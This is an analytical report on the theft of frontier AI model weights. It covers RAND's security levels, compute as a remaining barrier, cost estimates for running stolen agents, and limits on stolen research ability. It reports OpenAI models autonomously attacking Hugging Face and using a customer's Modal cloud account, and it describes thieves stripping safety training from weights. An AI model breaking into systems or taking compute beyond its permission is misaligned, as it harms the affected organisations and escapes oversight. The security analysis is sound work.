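# Compute as the last barrier after the theft of AI models that can do research or act on their own

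## What is left to stop a thief once a model has been stolen?

Stealing an AI model means copying its weights, the file of learned numbers that make up the model, without authorization. Whoever has that file can run the model without its developer. How much harm follows depends on what the model can do and what else the harm requires.

Someone using a stolen model to help build a biological or nuclear weapon still has to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory or plant. But a model that automates AI research or acts as an autonomous agent (an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction) does its work inside computers. Its thief therefore mainly needs compute, meaning the chips and chip time needed to train or run AI models.

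The United States already limits exports of advanced chips, cloud companies can check who rents theirs, and regulators could monitor data centers. If such measures reliably kept compute from a thief, a stolen research model would be of little use to them. Otherwise, the security around the weights is the last effective defense, which is a reason to build it to withstand the most capable states.

### What a copy contains

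A large language model has two parts. The architecture is a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, and the weights are the many billions of numbers those operations use. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that its predictions improve. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. A computer turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer and converts the result into the next piece of text. Any machine with enough memory and speed can do this arithmetic without contacting the developer.

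The thief therefore gets a trained model without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organization RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It named only two things that a thief still needs to use a model: inference compute and the architecture. The architecture is the smaller obstacle, because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

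*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That is true for using the model, but it overstates how much the weights help a thief improve on it. A thief who wants to build the next model may also need the training data, the source code and the staff's experience, which don't come with the weights.

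Most of the developer's controls are not stolen with the model. A company that sells access to a model can identify its customers, cap their use, keep logs, scan requests and answers with separate filters, and close accounts, but these controls run on the company's own servers and are not in the model file. The file does include the effects of training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that many safeguards are in or close to the weights, and that an adversary with the weights could remove these safeguards and redistribute the model.

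The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how users undo the safety training of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, by training them further on harmful examples. The developer cannot recall the copies or force a correction onto them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues expect similar risks from stolen weights, although the thief may start with a more capable model and has no reputation or business to protect.

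Keeping a model from ever learning something dangerous is one kind of safeguard that survives copying. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defenses added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. A developer might filter out parts of virology, but it is hard to see how one could do the same for AI research or autonomous work, because the leading companies are deliberately building those abilities.

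### The five security levels

People discussing how well a company should guard its weights mostly use RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attack that the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
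| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations that they care about most |

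The same intelligence agency can appear in both of the last two rows. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how badly a state wants the model, and a model that could speed up a country's whole AI program could plausibly be a top priority. RAND also worded the highest level more cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks at its level, while the most anyone could plausibly claim for SL5 is that it would thwart most of them.

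RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its outline for SL5 calls for keeping all weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection, and for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a top state attacker. Several AI companies now tie such security requirements to what their models can do.

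### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. It cited Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The two accounts are compatible because in both cases people with legitimate access passed the files on, without a break-in.

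No confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's weights appears to have become public since. The nearest case is Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two break-ins in October 2026. Fireworks confirmed that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the company's notice, specifies unfinished model weights. So outsiders have probably obtained weights of some kind by hacking, though from customers' accounts at a hosting company and not from a frontier developer.

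Distillation and "LLMjacking" are easy to confuse with the theft of weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation yields only an imitation, and the imitator still has to pay for training. In LLMjacking, criminals take over a company's paid access to a model and resell it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security teams found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and that charges at some organizations reached $1 million before the access ended. A provider can shut down a hijacked account, but it can't shut down a stolen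 copy of the weights.

The short list of known cases is weak evidence that states have not stolen weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. RAND points out that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never hears of the vast majority of top-level state operations.

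### Barriers that remain after a theft

A thief with a working copy may still lack materials, a laboratory or plant, people with practical skill, or compute. Which of these the thief needs depends on which of the four capabilities the thief wants to use.

| Capability of the stolen model | Materials | Laboratory or plant | Hands-on skill | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to build a biological weapon | Yes, but not always hard to get | Yes, sometimes modest | Yes, though good advice lowers the need | Little |
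| Helping to build a nuclear weapon | Yes: highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Yes, on an industrial scale | Yes | Little |
| Automating AI research | No | No | Little | Yes, to run the model and for experiments |
| Acting as an autonomous agent | No | No | Little | Yes, to run the model |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, and they produced a credible design. Even with advice from an AI model, anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material, which takes enrichment plants or reactors to make.

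The need for physical materials offers only limited protection against a thief who wants to use a stolen model to make biological weapons. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks it plausible that someone with the right expertise could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget and without very scarce materials. Most people can't do so because they lack the expertise, much of which a capable model could supply. Society could rebuild a barrier by restricting key materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis, the making of genetic material to order. Bengio and colleagues list screening DNA orders and customers as available defenses, but they find little evidence on how well such defenses work against risks from AI.

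Karnofsky expects automated AI research to depend relatively little on physical presence and to get fast feedback from experiments. He estimates that the top teams at the leading companies had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each in 2024, and that a model able to replace them could be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands. A state-backed program that was far behind could steal such a model and quickly catch up, or pull ahead if it spent more on automated research or took less care over safety. Karnofsky calls his essay a sketch and does not test this scenario in depth. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

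According to the same essay, a lack of chips could spoil the thief's plan. AI development depends on chip factories and the machines that equip them, both of which are scarce. Hundreds of thousands of simulated researchers need chips to run on (inference compute) and more chips to try out their ideas (experiment compute). A thief with few chips could run only a small number of these researchers and would have no chips left to test their ideas.

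An autonomous agent needs only enough compute to keep running, since it doesn't have to run experiments. Such agents already exist. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts an autonomous cyberattack that OpenAI models carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same models had also got into a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal and used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A capable agent may therefore be able to take compute for itself, which would make compute a weaker barrier than uranium.

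### Why compute looked controllable

The idea that outsiders could withhold compute has a serious basis. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared it with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and argued that compute is much the easiest for governments to act on. They gave four reasons:

- It is detectable. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips in large data centers, which draw a great deal of power and are hard to hide.
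- It is excludable. A chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a file.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and so write rules with numerical thresholds.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

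These properties make compute a chokepoint, a scarce input that an attacker must obtain and that someone else can deny. They apply best to training a large model. A thief does not need to train the stolen model and may be able to run it on far fewer chips, spread over several places or rented by the hour. Counting chips also does not reveal which model is running on them. Sellers can withhold only chips that a buyer does not yet have, and the states most able to steal a well-guarded model are likely to own large data centers already.

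### The argument in four steps

The case for guarding these models before anything else can protect against their misuse runs as follows.

1. **A thief who steals a model that automates AI research, or that acts on its own, needs little besides compute.** This would be wrong if the developer's data, code and experienced staff turned out to matter nearly as much as the weights.
2. **The compute needed is within the thief's reach.** The answer may differ between a criminal group that wants to run one agent and a state that wants to overtake a leading laboratory.
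3. **Controls from outside cannot reliably deny it.** These are chip export rules, checks on cloud customers and oversight of data centers. A control that fails to stop a thief may still slow one down or keep the operation small.
4. **So protection must come before the theft, in the security of the weights.** This follows if the first three steps hold. It does not settle how much security is enough: a demand for SL5 also assumes that the most capable states would make the theft a top priority, and that the harm would justify the cost of stopping them.

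## How much compute does it take to run a stolen model?

To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold it and enough speed to produce text at a useful rate. Anyone who knows the model's size can estimate both requirements with simple arithmetic. Leading developers mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, so outsiders have to base their estimates on open-weight models and assumptions.

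### Memory and speed

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes per parameter, which is two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits. The weights of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, take up 500 GB at 4 bits, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI.

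Each conversation needs working memory as well. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and all the tokens so far form its context. To write the next token, the model uses intermediate results from every earlier one. Recomputing them each time would be slow, so the chips store them in what engineers call the KV (key-value) cache. In Meta's Llama-2-70B, each of the 80 layers stores eight keys and eight values per token, each made up of 128 two-byte numbers:

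80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

A context of 50,000 tokens then takes about 16 GB of memory. Kimi K2.6 compresses its keys and values, so it needs only about 35,000 bytes per token, or 1.75 GB for the same context.

Speed depends on the active parameters. Many large models consist of numerous smaller networks, known as experts, and use only a few of them for any one token. Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives:

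tokens per second = (operations per second × utilization) ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that a system achieves in practice. The formula leaves out the operations that relate each new token to the earlier ones. These operations become significant when the context is long.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose the stolen model has 2 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and the thief stores it at 8 bits on H200 chips. NVIDIA lists the H200 as having 141 GB of memory and a top speed of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed relies on a shortcut that works when some of the weights are zero. In ordinary use, the maximum is half that, about 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the same figure for the older H100, which has the same computing speed but less memory.

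1. The weights take up 2 trillion × 1 byte = 2,000 GB.
2. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, so the thief needs two servers. Together they have 2,256 GB, which leaves 256 GB for working memory.
3. Each token takes 2 × 100 billion = 200 billion operations.
4. Sixteen chips can do about 31,700 trillion operations per second, or 3,170 trillion at 10% utilization.
5. Dividing that by 200 billion gives about 16,000 tokens per second.
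6. If each agent writes 50 tokens per second, the two servers can run about 320 agents.

The result shifts with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | H200 chips | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16,000 | 320 |
| 5% utilization | 16 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 30% utilization | 16 | 47,000 | 950 |
| Weights stored at 4 bits, on one server | 8 | 8,000 | 160 |
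| Twice the parameters, total and active | 32 | 16,000 | 320 |

Fifty tokens per second for every agent is optimistic on sixteen H200s. For each new token, the chips must read the weights from memory, and they read nearly all of them when serving dozens of agents together. The sixteen chips can read at most 76.8 terabytes per second, so one pass through 2,000 GB of weights takes at least 26 milliseconds, which limits each agent to about 38 tokens per second.

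Real systems fall well short of that maximum. Epoch AI compared its model of inference with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their top calculating speed but only 30% of their top speed for reading from memory. At 30%, each agent in the example would get about 12 tokens per second. A common technique called speculative decoding makes up much of the loss. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple the writing speed, which would bring each agent to about 35 tokens per second.

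### Why long contexts lower the figure

The other weak point in the example is working memory. The spare 256 GB gives each of the 320 agents 0.8 GB, which is enough for about 23,000 tokens of context in Kimi K2.6's compact format but fewer than 2,500 in Llama-2-70B's. If every agent has a context of 50,000 tokens, the two servers can hold about 150 agents in the compact format and 15 in Llama-2-70B's. Those 150 agents would write about 4,500 tokens per second in total, less than a third of the original estimate.

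Contexts of that length are normal for agents, which keep adding search results, files and program output to what they have already read. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 million model calls from a Microsoft research agent. The median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. The paper estimated, using Llama-2-70B's format, that one session in a hundred would need more working memory than an entire H100 has.

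Running agents in practice can take far more chips than the formula suggests. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents for up to 12 hours on tasks such as writing faster chip code and formal proofs. Their main model, Qwen3.8-27B, has only 27 billion parameters, yet they served about ten agents at a time on each group of four H200s, so 100 agents took 40 chips. At 10% utilization, the formula gives nearly 300 agents for every four chips, almost 30 times as many. Wang and colleagues were not trying to fit in as many agents as possible, since they wanted no team to wait.

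In *TripleKV*, Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) ran up to 20 agents on a single H100 chip with a 30-billion-parameter model. The weights and other overhead left 32 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a GB) for working memory. That was enough for about six contexts of 50,000 tokens, but the 20 agents together needed 127 GiB. However many agents were active, the chip worked on only four to nine requests at once, and the rest had to wait.

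Faster chips alone would not remove this memory limit. *Lachesis* (Yang, Lee et al., 2026) simulated a server with eight of the newer B200 chips and contexts of 128,000 tokens. The server's memory was full when each step took only about a quarter of the time allowed, so with more memory it could have handled more agents. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could run Kimi K2.6 at a total of 20 billion tokens per second with contexts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with contexts of 128,000. The lower figure is about 150 tokens per second per chip, enough for four agents at the 35 tokens per second each that Epoch AI took as the minimum.

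These studies used different models and chips, and they don't all count the same thing. Still, they suggest that one chip can serve only a few long-context agents at a time, rather than the twenty that the simple arithmetic gives.

A thief who can tolerate delays can run more agents on the same hardware. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a search or a program to finish, and Arya and colleagues found that the model was computing for only 5.6% of the time that its working memory had to stay available. The system can move the memory of waiting agents to cheaper storage and fetch it back later. Jaiswal and colleagues predicted when each agent would return, which cut the share of requests that had to wait for the disk from 45–76% to under 10%. Future hardware may also help. In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, replacing half of each chip's memory with a fast form of flash storage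 quadrupled the server's output.

### Running compared with training

Even with these corrections, running a model takes a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips and running it takes a few. Those training figures are about 600 to 6,000 times the sixteen chips in the hypothetical example.

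The gap looks even wider when measured in operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Sixteen H200s running at their full theoretical speed would take about 500 years to perform that many. Newer runs have probably been larger, since the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

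Barnett concludes from this gap that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to restrict every small cluster that could run it, which is much harder than watching the few clusters that could train one.

### Three scales of use

It takes little compute to run one copy but a great deal to run a workforce of them. The table scales up the two-server example, with contexts of 50,000 tokens and 15 to 150 agents per pair of servers. The rent is based on $4.54 per chip per hour, the rate that Wang and colleagues used for their H200s.

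| H200 chips | Agents running at once | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 to 150 | $1,700 |
| 400 | 400 to 3,700 | $44,000 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 to 370,000 | $4.4 million |

**A few servers** are enough to run an autonomous agent, or a team of them working on break-ins or fraud. A criminal group could afford to rent them. At 4,500 tokens per second, the rent comes to about 0.45 cents per thousand tokens. RAND gave a similar figure, under half a cent, in 2024 when it listed what a thief would still need after stealing the weights. A group with only one server could store the weights at 4 bits, with some loss of quality.

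A thief with hundreds of chips could run hundreds or thousands of agents, about as many as a large company has engineers. The chips don't have to be in one place, because each pair of servers runs its own copy of the model. But results don't improve in proportion to the number of agents. When Wang and colleagues ran agents independently and kept the best result, 50 agents achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 did. Small teams that shared their findings kept improving for longer. AI research also requires compute for experiments. On one task, which was to write faster chip code, a team of 100 agents used 40 chips to run the model and another 100 to test the code.

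A thief would need tens of thousands of chips to run the hundreds of thousands of simulated researchers that Karnofsky described. Renting them would cost about $1.6 billion a year, which a major state or a very large company could afford but hardly anyone else could. That is still a small fraction of the computing power that the leading AI companies have. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

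It is very uncertain how many human workers such numbers represent. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, switching to a method based on the computing speed of the human brain made the estimate about 500 times smaller.

### Why any fixed limit weakens

All these figures describe one moment. The compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so a limit that stops a thief today may not do so later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the reasoning for training, adapting an earlier analysis of data efficiency. Money buys operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and operations buy performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

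performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. As both improve over time, more people can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. In their example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

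The hardware part of the trend is fairly well measured. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for equal performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached an estimate near the top of that range by looking at how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. The estimate was still 44 without some models that had an unusually large effect on it.

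A thief with few chips may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. These were the move to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Someone training a small model would have gained much less from either.

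The cost of running models has fallen quickly. Epoch AI reports that the price of a fixed level of performance dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives a more cautious estimate of 5 to 10 a year, and warns that the decline may slow because small models distilled from large ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle in use. Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the decline has to come from smaller models, better software and lower margins.

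A thief can run a stolen model on cheaper chips and with better software as they become available, but the model itself stays the same size. To benefit from the other sources of progress, the thief has to distill it into a smaller model, or steal or download a newer one that does the same work with less compute. The wait for a downloadable model may be short. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI has also found that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the benchmark performance of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

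If the compute needed for a task fell fivefold a year, one that takes sixteen chips now would take about three next year and less than one the year after. Regulators who wanted to keep the same capability out of reach would have to lower their limit on compute just as fast, and each reduction would restrict many more harmless users.

The performance effect, by contrast, favors the leading developers, who will have better models by the time a thief can run the stolen one cheaply. Pilz and colleagues suggest using those better models for defense, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. This helps less in fields where attack is much easier than defense.

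A thief could also set a stolen research model to work on reducing its own need for chips, which could speed up the decline. Barnett expects models that can automate AI research to drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. How quickly this would succeed depends on how many experiments the work requires.

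## How far does stolen research ability go without a leading lab's compute?

The thief of a research model needs inference compute to run the AI researchers and experiment compute to test their ideas. At leading companies, most research compute seems to go to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of its models, and the other 90% for training runs that did not directly produce a public model. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute the labs use to run AI researchers, but that use is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

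A thief with few chips could have plenty of AI researchers but little compute for their experiments. It could still do useful work on small models, but would probably fall behind the leading lab again. How far behind depends partly on whether good thinking can replace experiments, and the evidence on that conflicts. Even if it fell behind, the thief could reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than it would have without the theft.

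### What the experiments cost

Two 2026 studies recorded how much AI agents spent on their own thinking and how much they spent on experiments. The larger study, *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters that had learned to predict text but little else. The agents had to do its post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and write code. Each agent had a server with eight GPUs, the chips that most AI work runs on. The agents could use public data but could not use another model as a teacher, and humans gave them no research advice.

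In 104 hours the agents raised the model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. Qwen's own post-trained version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents never saw, the agents' version scored 48.2 and Qwen's scored 47.9. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the agents' version performed about as well as Qwen's. Qwen's separate reasoning version scored higher than both, with 80.5 on the first set and 63.0 on the second.

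The experiments took 3,086 GPU-hours, which would cost about $10,800 to rent. Running the agents cost $1,074, or 9% of the total. The agents spent less than 4% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish, so extra agents would mostly have waited too. The team reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, but the last six points cost another $8,000.

A small company or a criminal group could afford such a campaign. But the agents started from a base model that Qwen had already paid to train, and much of their public training data came from stronger models. Post-training a stolen frontier model would cost far more. Training compute per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, so the same campaign on a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about 25 times the GPU time, or some $270,000. If that model had 2 trillion total parameters, it would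 also need hundreds of chips, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. A state could easily pay for this and would not have to train a new model from scratch.

In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, a team should adopt. The agent had four GPUs and found the right answer in 19 hours. Its thinking made up very little of the cost, with about $2 spent on tokens and $520 on GPU time.

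Most of that GPU time was unnecessary. It was clear within half an hour that eight of the nine candidates could not meet the stated requirements, yet the agent trained all of them to the end. A careful engineer would have stopped those runs and finished in four hours.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight models on nine such tasks, using a simulated GPU that plays back the timing and results of real training runs. The models used 52% of their GPU time for work needed to reach the answer and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Asking the models to hurry or to keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem. A program that made them plan first and stopped runs that had become pointless removed over 80% of the extra time across five models.

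That program is open source, so a thief could use it too. If a thief's agents wasted as much as these did, eliminating all the waste would nearly double the useful work from the same chips. The real gain would probably be smaller, because Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which agents tend to waste time.

### Can better judgment replace experiments?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single H100. Each attempt was limited to 40 GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

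The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On tasks like these, the model would need about ten days to match what an expert could achieve in 23 days on the same chips.

These experiments were small, and the agents cost more than the GPU time. With Opus 4.8 in both roles, an average attempt used $190 of model access, while the full budget of 40 GPU-hours comes to $100 at the price Jaffe and Sherburn assumed.

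| Study | Running the agents | GPU time for experiments | Agents' share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athanor, whole campaign | $1,074 | $10,800 | 9% |
| ComputeWise, the optimizer run | about $2 | about $520 | under 1% |
| TasteVal, average attempt with Opus 4.8 | $190 | up to $100 | about two thirds |

The split evidently depends on the size of the experiments and how much the agents think between experiments. A thief with few chips could run small experiments and have the agents think for longer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this strategy by making Claude Opus 5.0 think at length while its experiments ran. The model used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, at 53% higher total cost, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

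Another way to save compute is to predict a result without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. The simplest forecast is that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. The best model forecasts have closed about half the gap between that simple forecast and that limit. At the present rate, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

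None of this gives the thief an advantage over the lab, which has the same model and soon has better ones. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, the lab's newest model would be 16 times as efficient with experiments as the stolen copy, though the trend is uncertain enough that the figure could be anywhere from 5 to over 100. The quality of the final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, so by that measure the lab's model would be less than twice as good after a year.

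TasteVal probably overstates how well models would do at a thief's real research. Its tasks had quick, clear scores, and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no invented methods. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the result may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The agents in the Athanor study likewise got their results by combining known methods.

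### A ceiling on what more researchers can add

Economists describe the trade-off between researchers and compute with a production function, a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. The usual one assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labor, human or AI. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The number r measures how easily one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the two are interchangeable, and the further r falls below zero, the less useful either one is without more of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − r).

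Suppose a thief could run an unlimited number of researchers. If r is negative, Lʳ shrinks toward zero as L grows, and only the compute term is left:

Y → (aKʳ)^(1/r) = K × a^(1/r)

Let K = 1 and L = 1 stand for a leading lab's present compute and staff, so that Y = 1 is its present research output. If compute stays at K = 1, output can never exceed a ceiling of a^(1/r), however many researchers there are. With equal weights on compute and staff (a = 0.5), the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2 times the lab's present output for r = −1, and 0.5^(−5) = 32 times for r = −0.2.

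| r | σ | Ceiling with the lab's compute | Ceiling with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 0.57 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 3.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | none | none |

If r is −1, a thief with a tenth of the lab's compute could never exceed a fifth of the lab's present research output. If r is −0.2, the thief could in principle do more than three times as much research as the lab does now, but only with an enormous workforce. With ten times the lab's present research labor, the thief would produce 0.6 times as much research as the lab does now, and with a thousand times the labor, 1.5 times as much.

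The lab can also run the model, and it can run more copies. In this formula, a thief with a tenth of the lab's experiment compute and a tenth of its simulated researchers would do a tenth of its research, whatever the value of r. The dispute over r therefore matters much more to how fast either could go than to the gap between them.

A tenth of the research can produce more than a tenth of the progress, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. The rate of progress depends on research output raised to the power λ. If λ were 0.5, a tenth of the research would give almost a third of the progress (0.1^0.5 ≈ 0.32).

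### The dispute over the real value

Economists usually find that r is negative in other industries. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to r = −0.4. It argued that if AI research were similar, a shortage of compute would stop any acceleration from software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from studies in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas automated research could multiply labor by thousands or more. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers might also be smarter and faster.

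Davidson also finds the resulting ceilings too low to believe. With r = −0.4, even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times as fast as today. He thinks they could do better by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping them early. The optimizer run in ComputeWise partly supports him, since stopping early would have cut its 19 hours to four, but a lab can make that saving only once.

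Davidson's other main argument is that experiments, rather than compute itself, are the scarce input. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments on models of a given ability. He concludes that r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case research would speed up a great deal before compute held it back. He calls the piece a rough research note and says he could change his mind.

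A critic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and that these do not get cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ both with and without this assumption. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 yearly observations in all. Their method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per researcher:

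ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

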